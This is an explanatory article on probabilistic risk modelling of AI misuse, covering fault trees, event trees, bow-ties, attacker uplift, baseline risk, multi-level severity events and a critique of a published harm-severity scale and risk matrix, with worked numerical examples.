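# Grading harm and attacker uplift in risk models of AI misuse

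## Fault trees, event trees and AI misuse

Risk modelling of AI misuse is the attempt to estimate how often people will use AI to do serious harm, how they will do it, and how bad the harm will be. The field is young and takes most of its methods from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers had to estimate the probability of accidents that had rarely or never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on the technical side of the subject, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) both draw on two of these methods, the fault tree and the event tree.

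### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from one unwanted event to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. The unwanted event is the root of the tree, which engineers draw at the top and call the top event. The basic events at the bottom are component failures, human errors or outside shocks that the analyst has chosen not to break down further. Logic gates connect the basic events to the top event. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does.

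*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that AI researchers still cite, gives a small example. Water reaches a reactor through a single valve followed by two parallel pumps, either of which can supply enough on its own. The top event, "no flow of water to reactor", occurs if the valve fails closed, OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 fail to run.

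A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of those events were removed. The water system has two minimal cut sets, the valve alone and the pair of pumps, which are easy to see from the plumbing. In a tree with hundreds of events, where nobody could see them by inspection, listing the minimal cut sets shows the analyst which small combinations of events need attention.

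The arithmetic follows the gates. Suppose, for illustration, that the valve fails on 1 demand in 100, that each pump fails on 1 in 10, and that the three failures are independent of one another:

P(both pumps fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

P(no water) = 0.01 + 0.01 − (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0199

The subtraction removes the case in which the valve and both pumps fail together, which the sum counts twice. The two poor pumps are together as dependable as the good valve, and the reactor gets no water on about 2% of demands.

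That result assumes that the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply, so that whenever one stops the other stops too, the chance of losing both is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the chance of no water rises to 0.109, more than five times the first answer. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, count the independence assumption among the main limitations of the method. They also note that the method relies on expert judgement and that AND and OR gates cannot express everything an analyst might want.

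In a fault tree of AI misuse, the basic events are mostly steps of an attack, and the "failure" at the top is the attacker's success. A cut set is a complete route to harm. AND gates help the defender, because blocking any one input blocks the route. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) sketches such a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. The events below the top event are the production of convincing fake media, human reviewers failing to notice it, the targeting of persuadable voters, and amplification by a platform's recommendation algorithms.

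### Event trees and the bow-tie

An event tree runs the other way, from a cause to its possible outcomes. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* entry, the tree starts with an initiating event, which is a challenge to the plant's operation. It then branches on whether each system that could respond succeeds or fails, until every branch ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. Analysts commonly use the two kinds of tree together. For example, an event tree may have a branch for the failure of emergency cooling, and analysts calculate that branch's probability using a fault tree with the failure as its top event.

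Touzet and colleagues give an example of an event tree for AI misuse. The initiating event is the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they do not, whether critical infrastructure fails. The end states range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

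The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, each conditional on the events before it. Suppose the chance that criminals adapt the model is 0.5, the chance that defences then miss the attack is 0.2, and the chance that infrastructure then fails is 0.1. The path to grid failure has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The path where defences miss the attack but the infrastructure holds, which we treat as the minor disruption, has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The remaining 0.90 covers cases where nobody adapts the model or the defences catch the attack. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an event tree can usefully represent several end states, some much worse than others.

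A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at a critical event. The fault tree on the left shows the event's causes, the event tree on the right shows its consequences, and analysts mark controls that might help on each side. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses misuse as its example. The critical event is an AI system giving out information on how to make biological weapons, and the consequences include someone making and using such a weapon.

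Fault trees and bow-ties use the term "top event" differently. For Vesely and colleagues, who write about fault trees, it is generally a complete or catastrophic failure. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which uses bow-ties for aircraft hazards, uses the term for the knot, which its *Creating BowTies* guide describes as "undesirable but recoverable". The difference is large in the biological example, because a dangerous answer from a chatbot is far less serious than an epidemic. Here "top event" has the fault-tree meaning, the undesired outcome at the root whose causes the tree sets out.

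### Risk as a set of scenarios

Neither kind of tree defines risk. The definition that most of this literature relies on comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

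R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance whenever their products match. They preferred "probability and consequence", and proposed ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one downward. The result, which they called the risk curve, shows the chance of each level of damage or worse. In the phishing example, the chance of grid failure is 0.01, and the chance of minor disruption or worse is 0.10. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels. She considers the average loss insufficient for a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the extremes.

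Curves can't always be ranked, because one design may be safer against small losses and another against large ones. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a decision-maker can reduce each curve to a single number by assigning a value to every level of damage, but warned that this loses a great deal of information.

A more basic criticism of reactor safety studies was that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category and estimating its probability from the evidence that nothing in it had happened yet. This is a fair answer for a reactor type with many years of operation, but a much weaker one for AI models, which developers replace before anyone has gathered a comparable record.

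### Misuse, attackers and safeguards

In this literature, AI misuse means a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, for instance in a cyber or biological attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists it separately from loss of control and misalignment, where the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour.

Probabilities are harder to calculate for an intelligent adversary than for a valve, because the adversary learns. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will use those failures to design the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Paté-Cornell notes that attackers also choose targets partly by how hard they are to get into, so a stronger defence in one place can send them to another. For such cases she recommends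 game analysis, which models both sides' moves and what each side knows about the other.

The type of attacker matters a good deal. For cyber attacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It runs from OC1, amateur efforts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states. Three broad groups are enough for most purposes: novices, who lack the skill for a serious attack; skilled groups, such as organised criminals, who can already mount some attacks but are short of time, people or particular expertise; and states, which can hire experts and wait. The actor, target and type of attack must also form a realistic combination. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations from the lists they used and discarded unrealistic ones,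 such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target.

Uplift is the change in what an attacker can do with an AI system compared with the same attacker without it. The attacker must be the same in both cases because a chatbot that explains something every specialist knows may give a novice a lot of uplift and a state laboratory none. Drawing on earlier work on AI-enabled cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues distinguish help that makes an attack better from help that lets the attacker carry out more attacks. They also allow for help that makes previously infeasible attacks possible. The amount of help can range from saving a little time to removing the attacker's last obstacle.

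Safeguards are measures meant to stop or weaken misuse. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), monitor use for suspicious patterns, or ban accounts. Kaplan and Garrick wrote the relation loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a large liner. More safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero. A model's dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense. Touzet and colleagues and Murray and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly measure capabilities without estimating how likely or how large the harm is.

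### The baseline without AI

Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline risk, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate the same quantities with AI available. The difference is the marginal risk. They separate the two because criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so adding up the damage from all cyber attacks would attribute to AI a great deal of harm that would have happened anyway.

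Suppose that a group of attackers makes 100 attempts a year without AI and succeeds in 2% of them, or 2 successful attacks. With AI, the group makes 150 attempts and succeeds in 3%, or 4.5 successful attacks, so the marginal risk is 2.5 successful attacks a year. The extra attempts alone would have added 1, and so would the higher success rate alone. Together they add 2.5 rather than 2 because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts. This is one reason Murray and colleagues separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.

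The baseline is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Murray and colleagues build theirs from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. To test the review, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert disputed all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, in a field with unusually many past attacks to draw on. For biological weapons the record is thin, and the absence of attacks in recent years gives at most an upper bound on the rate. Touzet and colleagues note more generally that missing data on the world without AI is itself a problem, since any error in the baseline carries over into the marginal risk.

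### Where to put the top event

An analyst building a fault tree first chooses the top event, and the tree then contains only what contributes to that event. Vesely and colleagues warned that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it too narrow. They also made a good case for working with complete failures, because people can argue endlessly about whether an aircraft is a success but have little to discuss if it crashes in flames. They thought partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, were difficult to model because they vary continuously.

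Vesely and colleagues illustrated failure as a scale, using the example of a man who drives to his office and hopes to arrive at 8:30. At the mild end, he loses a hubcap, which doesn't delay him. Heavy traffic that makes him late is more serious, followed by an accident that damages the car, and at the far end he is killed or crippled. Broken windscreen wipers rank near the bottom of the scale in clear weather and much higher in heavy rain. A fault tree for the journey has to define failure as a single point on that scale, and Vesely and colleagues held that the method is properly used for failures at the catastrophic end.

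An aircraft crash is easy to define as a top event, but misuse seldom has such a clear threshold. A cyber attack may close a hospital's booking system for an afternoon or a region's hospitals for a month, and "destabilises a democratic election" could cover a wide range of outcomes. If an analyst defines the top event as an attack that causes at least $1 billion of damage, the model ignores differences in severity on either side of that threshold. It counts a $900 million attack as no event at all and a $50 billion attack the same as a $1 billion one.

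## From one catastrophe to ordered levels of harm

A multi-state top event takes one of several ordered severity levels, S, from S = 0 (no harm) to S = m (the worst class of harm). An ordinary top event, which has a single threshold and either happens or does not, is the special case m = 1.

The basic events keep their two values. Each step of an attack either succeeds (xᵢ = 1) or fails (xᵢ = 0), and the severity level depends only on which steps succeed:

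S = φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Reliability engineers call φ the structure function. It encodes the same information as a fault tree's gates, except that its output can be any whole number from 0 to m. *Algebraic reliability of multi-state k-out-of-n systems* (2020) classifies this arrangement as a multi-state system with binary components.

### One graded event as several ordinary ones

A multi-state top event is equivalent to m ordinary top events, "S ≥ 1", "S ≥ 2" and so on up to "S ≥ m", each of which either happens or does not. *Joint signature of two or more systems with applications to multistate systems* (2014), a mathematical paper on reliability, sets out the proof. For each level k, let φₖ equal 1 if φ is at least k, and 0 otherwise. Then

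φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

An outcome at level 3, for instance, makes φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ equal to 1 and all the others 0, so the sum is 3. This is the only way to split φ into two-valued functions with φ₁ ≥ φ₂ ≥ … ≥ φₘ. Block and Savits had noticed the same thing in the 1980s. This split lets an analyst draw m ordinary fault trees over one set of basic events and analyse each with ordinary methods.

The probability that harm reaches level k or worse, P(S ≥ k), is the exceedance probability of that level. It cannot rise with k, because every outcome at level k + 1 or worse is also an outcome at level k or worse. The probability of exactly level k is the difference between two neighbours:

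P(S = k) = P(S ≥ k) − P(S ≥ k + 1)

For the worst level, the second term is zero. Plotting the exceedance probabilities against k gives a stepped version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Nuclear analysts often present their results as such a curve. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* uses its statistical name, the complementary cumulative distribution function.

AND and OR gates can represent the trees only if harm never falls when one more step succeeds, but attacks sometimes break this rule. For example, an intruder who spreads quickly through a network may alert the defenders and do less damage than one who stayed put. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, use an additional gate that could help. Its output occurs only if the input occurs and a stated preventing condition, such as detection, does not.

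### An extortion attack with three levels

Suppose that criminals try to extort money from a company by attacking its network. Harm reaches level 1 if they gain access, which happens in 10% of attempts. It reaches level 2 if they also spread through the network, which has a probability of 0.30 given access. It reaches level 3 if the company then fails to recover its systems, which has a probability of 0.20 given both access and spread. The numbers are invented, and they give these exceedance probabilities per attempt:

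P(S ≥ 1) = 0.10

P(S ≥ 2) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

P(S ≥ 3) = 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006

Subtracting neighbours gives the probability of each level.

| Severity level | What happens | P(S ≥ k) | P(S = k) | Minimal cut set for S ≥ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No access | 1 | 0.90 | none |
| 1 | Access only | 0.10 | 0.07 | access |
| 2 | Access and spread, but the company recovers | 0.03 | 0.024 | access, spread |
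| 3 | Access, spread and failed recovery | 0.006 | 0.006 | access, spread, failed recovery |

The level probabilities add up to 1, since every attempt ends at exactly one level. The exceedance probabilities should not be added, because their sum (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.006 = 0.136) counts every level 3 attack three times.

With a binary top event, the analyst would have had to choose one of the three thresholds. If the top event were access, 70% of the "catastrophes" would be break-ins that went no further. If it were failed recovery, the model would leave out 94% of the break-ins, including every one where the attackers spread through the network but the company recovered.

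### Why each level has its own cut sets

*BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) defines minimal cut sets for any element of a fault tree, including the top event. "S ≥ 1", "S ≥ 2" and "S ≥ 3" can therefore all be elements of one tree, each with its own minimal cut sets. *Stable Coherent Systems* (2024) likewise defines minimal cuts separately for each level of system performance.

In the extortion example, the three events form a chain, and each level's cut set is the one before it plus one more event. An OR gate makes the differences more interesting. Suppose that the criminals can also threaten to publish confidential data, and that stealing such data counts as level 2 harm whether or not they spread through the network. Level 2 now needs access AND (spread OR data theft), while level 3 still needs access, spread and failed recovery. If data theft has a probability of 0.20 given access,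 and is then independent of spread:

P(spread or data theft, given access) = 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44

P(S ≥ 2) = 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044

Level 2 now has two minimal cut sets, {access, spread} and {access, data theft}. Level 3 has the same one as before, and its probability is still 0.006.

Data theft does not appear in any cut set for level 3, so making it impossible would not change P(S ≥ 3), though it would lower P(S ≥ 2) from 0.044 back to 0.03. Perfect backups would cut P(S ≥ 3) to zero but leave P(S ≥ 2) at 0.044. Only stopping access would lower the probability at every level. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) treats each minimal cut set as a potential root cause of the failure, and every event in it as a cause. On that view, data theft can cause a moderate outcome but not the worst one, so a single list of causes for "a successful attack" would mix causes of different levels of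 harm.

Some of the literature on multi-state systems assumes that a system can change by only one level at a time. *Joint signature of two or more systems with applications to multistate systems* drops this assumption as unnatural. It would be unnatural for misuse too, because blocking access turns what would have been a level 3 attack into no harm without passing through levels 2 and 1.

### Why separately built trees can disagree

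This works only if the trees for the different levels share the same basic events. Suppose one team builds a tree for level 2 and arrives at the 0.03 above. Another team builds its own tree for level 3, includes a way in through a supplier that the first team missed, makes more pessimistic assumptions about recovery, and arrives at 0.04. The probability of exactly level 2 is then 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, which is impossible.

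Trees can be inconsistent even when their probabilities are in the right order and no negative probability reveals the mistake, as a pair of functions from *Joint signature of two or more systems with applications to multistate systems* shows. Suppose the tree for mild harm needs event 1 AND (event 2 OR event 3), and the tree for severe harm needs event 2 AND event 3. If the three events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, mild harm has a probability of 0.375 and severe harm 0.25. Subtraction gives 0.125 for harm that is mild and no worse, but the correct figure is 0.25. Subtraction fails because the trees are not nested. When events 2 and 3 occur without event 1, severe harm occurs without the supposedly easier mild harm.

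The simplest fix is to connect the severe event to the mild tree through an OR gate, so that "mild or worse" always includes severe harm. In this example, the probability of "mild or worse" rises to 0.5, and subtracting 0.25 then gives the right answer.

An analyst could easily miss such a gap in a large tree. With BFL, the logic that Nicoletti and colleagues devised for questions about fault trees, an analyst can check whether one element always occurs when another does, whichever basic events occur. An analyst could use it to check that "S ≥ 3" always implies "S ≥ 2", and if it does not, the method produces a counterexample. The check covers only the logic of the tree, so two teams that share a tree but assign different probabilities to access can still produce inconsistent figures.

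### Grading inside the fault tree or after it

So far the grading has been inside the fault tree. The alternative is to end the fault tree at a binary event and grade what follows with an event tree, as in a bow-tie. For the extortion attack, the binary event would be access, with probability 0.10. The event tree then branches on whether the attackers spread and, if they do, on whether the company recovers:

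Access only: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07

Spread, then recovery: 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.024

Spread, then failed recovery: 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006

These are the same level probabilities as before. When the events form a simple chain, either arrangement works.

An event tree is the more natural choice when the order of events matters, as it does when defenders respond to an attack in progress, because a static fault tree does not represent time. An event tree also clearly shows what each response contributes. But an event tree with ten yes-or-no branches can have more than a thousand end states, which the analyst has to sort into severity levels, and it does not directly show which combinations of earlier failures lead to each level. A fault tree with graded elements gives the cut sets for each level and shows when one basic event contributes to several levels.

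The main weakness of the bow-tie is the connection between its two trees. In Arnaboldi and Aspinall's formal definition, only the shared root links the two trees, so the only information that passes from one to the other is that the critical event has happened. Information about how it happened is lost unless the analyst deliberately carries it over.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers have long graded accidents after a binary event. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes three analyses called Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3. These are stages of analysis, not severity levels, so "stage" is the clearer word here.

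The first stage estimates how often accidents will damage the reactor core. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the event-tree paths that end in core damage. They can use the total to identify which failures in the plant matter most for protecting the core. The total does not measure whether radioactivity would escape, so a damaged core inside an intact containment building counts the same as one inside a breached building.

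The second stage starts from the core damage accidents and follows how the containment and other systems respond. It estimates how often radioactive material will escape, and the type, amount and timing of each release. These estimates are not enough to predict how many people would be hurt, because that also depends on where the wind carries the material, how many people live there and whether they evacuate before it arrives.

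The third stage adds the weather, the surrounding population, emergency response and land use. It estimates early deaths, later deaths from cancer, and economic costs such as evacuation and decontamination. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page notes that only this stage can estimate the overall risk to the public, or provide figures to compare with the two health objectives the regulator adopted in 1986. In the regulator's example of a graded third-stage result, an accident might create one chance in a million that a person living nearby receives a dose equivalent to a chest X-ray, and one in a billion that some people develop cancer over the next 50 years.

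A misuse model that ends with "the attacker succeeds" resembles the first stage. An analyst can use it to compare routes to success, but cannot compare its result with a limit stated in deaths or dollars.

Each stage of a nuclear risk analysis depends on the output of the previous one, which describes the accidents as well as estimating their frequency. What happens after core damage depends partly on the condition of the plant. A loss of electrical power, for example, could both lead to core damage and disable equipment that protects the containment. Analysts therefore sort first-stage accidents into "plant damage states", so that the next stage can treat all the accidents in one state alike. They later sort second-stage outcomes into release categories. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide on second-stage analysis (IAEA, 2025) devotes a chapter to grouping accidents into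 plant damage states.

The precedent suits the structure of a misuse model, but its subject matter is less similar. After core damage, a reactor accident develops mainly through physical processes and people's efforts to limit it. An attacker, however, keeps making decisions after a break-in, and the skill used to get in also affects how far the attack goes.

### Proposals to put severity into the tree

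Few researchers have tried to add the severity of consequences to static fault trees. For the doctoral dissertation *Development of a Severity Measure for Fault Tree Analysis*, Lau (2019) searched for peer-reviewed articles that did so without relying on another method to assess severity. Only one of the 112 results was relevant, a 2009 study by Lindhe and colleagues. It measured harm by how long a system failure lasted and how many people it affected, but it used a dynamic fault tree.

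Lau proposed a more general method. The top event remains binary, but the analyst also considers the harm done by each intermediate event. The analyst estimates the probability that each of these events leads to each class of harm, from none to catastrophic, and multiplies it by the probability of the event itself. The analyst then traces which intermediate events each minimal cut set triggers, adds up the results for each class, and ranks the cut sets separately by their contribution to each class.

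Lau tested the method on a published model of drone accidents, filling in two probabilities that the model lacked. The tree had twelve minimal cut sets. By the traditional measure, the two most important were single faults, each accounting for about 49% of the probability of the top event. Neither contributed to catastrophic outcomes, which came entirely from two other cut sets that each accounted for less than 0.5% of the top event's probability. An engineer who followed the traditional ranking would have worked on the most frequent faults and done nothing about the catastrophic outcomes.

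Safety professionals who tried both methods in prototype software rated Lau's more useful but more work, and all but one strongly preferred it. This is encouraging evidence that practitioners want the information, but their opinions cannot show whether the method gives the right answers.

Lau's method counts some harm more than once, because it adds up the harm from events in a fault tree as if they were separate, when they often occur together. In the drone model, a collision with terrain is also a collision with an external object, and it also counts towards the top event, damage to a person or property. The probability of minor harm is 0.0176 at the top event but 0.0498 in the system total, nearly three times as much. Adding up exceedance probabilities is the same mistake. A multi-state top event avoids it by assigning one level of harm to each attempt. Lau also assumes that basic events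 are independent, but an attacker's steps often depend on each other.

Security researchers have made a similar change to attack trees, which use the same gates to show how an attacker could reach a goal. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) assigns damage to every node because attacks that miss the final goal can still do harm. In the paper's example, thieves use explosives on a cash machine and fail to get the money, but wreck the machine.

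Their main illustration is a factory where the attacker's goal is to stop production. A cyber attack that does this costs the attacker 1 unit and causes $200,000 of damage. Breaking in and destroying the production robot also stops production, but it costs 5 units and causes $310,000 of damage, because the owner also loses the robot and a door. An intruder who only gets through the door causes $10,000 of damage without reaching the goal. In a binary tree, the first two attacks would count as equal and the third would not count.

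Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga also proved that damage values on the nodes can represent any pattern of harm in which doing more never causes less damage, so grading inside the tree is very flexible. But finding the most damaging attack within an attacker's budget is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large tree. Their methods were quick when no node fed into more than one other. They left open the case where a node can feed into several others and steps may fail, which is the usual situation in a misuse model with several severity levels.

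### When a separate consequence model is enough

One could reasonably object that the top event doesn't need grading. The analyst could keep an ordinary fault tree, calculate the probability of the binary event, and leave severity to a separate consequence model. This would be simpler, and different experts could work on each part.

The objection is correct if the causes of the event do not also affect its severity. In symbols, if E is the binary event and c is any of the ways it can come about, the condition is:

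P(S = k | E, c) = P(S = k | E) for every c and every k

The extortion example shows what happens when this fails. Suppose that the attackers gain access either through an ordinary employee's account, with probability 0.08, or through an administrator's account, with probability 0.02, and never through both. The probability of spread is 0.20 with an ordinary account and 0.70 with an administrator's account, which can reach more systems. The totals are the same as before. The probability of access is 0.10, and P(S ≥ 2) is (0.08 × 0.20) + (0.02 × 0.70) = 0.03. A separate consequence model that uses the average probability of spread, 0.30, gives the correct P(S ≥ 2).

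Now suppose the company can afford one improvement. It can either halve the chance of access through ordinary accounts or completely protect the administrators' accounts.

| Improvement | P(access) | P(S ≥ 2) with a fixed 0.30 | P(S ≥ 2) by type of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Halve access through ordinary accounts | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Protect administrators' accounts | 0.08 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

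The wrong improvement looks better under the separate model. Protecting administrators' accounts prevents more of the serious break-ins, even though protecting ordinary accounts prevents more break-ins overall. The fixed figure of 0.30 was an average over a particular mix of break-ins, and each improvement changes that mix. So a consequence model can be accurate for the present situation and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose between defences.

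The response to an event can also depend on its cause. Arnaboldi and Aspinall use the example of the Facebook outage of October 2021, when a faulty configuration change took down all the company's services for about six hours. A security response then cut off remote access to the servers, which made the disruption worse because engineers had to reach them physically. Cutting off access is sensible when an intruder has caused the failure, but here engineers needed access to fix an error quickly. A consequence model that recorded only that the servers were down could not have shown whether this response would help.

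The same problem is probably common in AI misuse, because an attacker's skill affects both the chance of success and the harm that follows. Help from an AI system may also affect both, if the system helps with the break-in and the later steps.

The analyst can keep the separate consequence model by splitting the binary event into the versions that matter for severity, as with plant damage states. Here the versions are "access through an ordinary account" and "access through an administrator's account", and each gets its own consequence probabilities. The first part of the model then has a graded output, so the analyst has to accept a multi-state event where the two parts join.

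BFL can help an analyst decide whether the split is necessary. Nicoletti and colleagues treat two elements of a tree as independent if no basic event influences both. An analyst who puts the causes of a break-in and the causes of its severity into one tree can check whether they share any basic events. If they do, a single average will not be safe. Finding none is weaker evidence that the two are independent. If the analyst has left the attacker's skill out of the tree, for example, they will appear independent even though that skill affects both.

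## Drawing the lines between levels and setting a limit for each

The levels in the extortion example depended on how far the attackers got. That works for one kind of attack, but comparing a network intrusion with the release of a pathogen requires levels based on the harm itself, so that level 3 means roughly the same amount of harm whatever caused it. The analyst must then decide where each level begins, and may also set a maximum acceptable probability for each.

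### Six levels, from one death to 500 million

Wisakanto and colleagues present a scale of this kind, with six Harm Severity Levels, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They set the start of each level as a number of deaths, then translated that number into equivalent amounts of other harms, such as damage in dollars. If S = 0 covers anything smaller, the scale gives a multi-state top event with m = 6. The fifth column below shows the damage at which each level starts divided by the deaths at which it starts.

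| Level | Name | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Damage per death | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | The Second World War |
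| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | A third world war |

The numbers of deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The upper end of level 1 is the eighth Fibonacci number, 21. The upper end of each later level is the previous one multiplied by the next number in the sequence:

Level 1: 21

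Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714

Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270

Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030

Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

These numbers, rounded, are where levels 2 to 6 begin. The formula puts the upper limit of level 6 at about 117 billion deaths, many times the number of people alive, so in practice the limit is the death of everyone.

Each band is wider than the one before. The worst outcome in level 2 is about 35 times as bad as the mildest, and in level 5 it is over 140 times as bad. Wisakanto and colleagues widened the bands because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one. This is a fair reason, but it doesn't explain why they used the Fibonacci sequence in particular, and they picked the starting number to give practical sizes. Outcomes with 4 million and 400 million deaths are both at level 5, so a safeguard could prevent 99% of the deaths in a pandemic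 without changing its level.

### Two mistakes in the scale

In the damage column, a death is valued at $10 million in levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but at $1 million in level 4. At $10 million per death, level 4 would start at $400 billion, so the $40 billion in the table is probably a mistake. The scale's use of Hurricane Katrina as an example of level 3 also suggests this, because Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage, which would put it at level 4 as the table stands. The low figure for level 6 is easier to understand, because at $10 million per death the level would start at $5 quadrillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

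The scale also has a row for people who lose their jobs and stay unemployed for a year or more. The first four levels start at 300, 6,000, 200,000 and 12 million people, or about 300 for each death at the same level. Level 5 starts at 15,000, though the same ratio would give about a billion. Taken literally, an attack that put 20,000 people out of work would reach the thresholds for levels 2 and 5 but not 3 and 4. Separately built fault trees disagreed because of the same lack of nesting, but here the problem is in the definitions of the levels.

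Both mistakes are easy to correct, but an assessor who looked up a level without checking the arithmetic could easily miss them.

### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

Wisakanto and colleagues also sort probabilities into bands, most of which span a factor of ten. For each scenario, the assessor estimates the probability of an outcome at a given severity level within a set period, such as one or five years. A risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity, then gives a rating from 0 to 9.

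| Probability in the period | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
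| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Another band covers probabilities of one in a trillion or less, but no band covers those between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, such as one in a billion.

One way to test the ratings is to multiply the lowest probability in a cell by the lowest number of deaths, which gives the smallest expected number of deaths the cell can represent. Six cells have a rating of 6:

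| Severity level | Lowest probability | Lowest number of deaths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 700 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 350 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 million | 35 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 million | 500 million | 50 |
| 6 | 1 in 100 million | 500 million | 5 |

The products differ by a factor of 70, but the rating is the same.

The matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 5 chance of killing 1,000 people (200 expected deaths) and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 100 million (50,000 expected deaths). The first gets a rating of 7 and the second a rating of 6, although the second has 250 times as many expected deaths. Giving extra weight to catastrophes, as some people would, can't justify this ranking, because the lower-rated scenario is the more catastrophic one.

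This happens because the steps in severity are larger than the steps in probability. Moving up one row multiplies the probability by ten, while moving one column to the right multiplies the deaths by between 20 and 143. Either move typically raises the rating by one point, so the matrix gives severity too little weight. It partly compensates at levels 5 and 6, where the rating falls more slowly as the probability drops.

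The matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one only when one scenario is likelier and the other is more severe. Comparisons in AI misuse are usually of this kind, for example between frequent fraud and a very rare biological attack.

Wisakanto and colleagues have good reasons for using coarse bands. Assessors cannot calculate the probability of an unprecedented attack from past events, and people are poor at telling one very low probability from another. A precise figure would suggest knowledge the assessor does not have. Broad bands also save assessors from working out a separate margin of error for every estimate.

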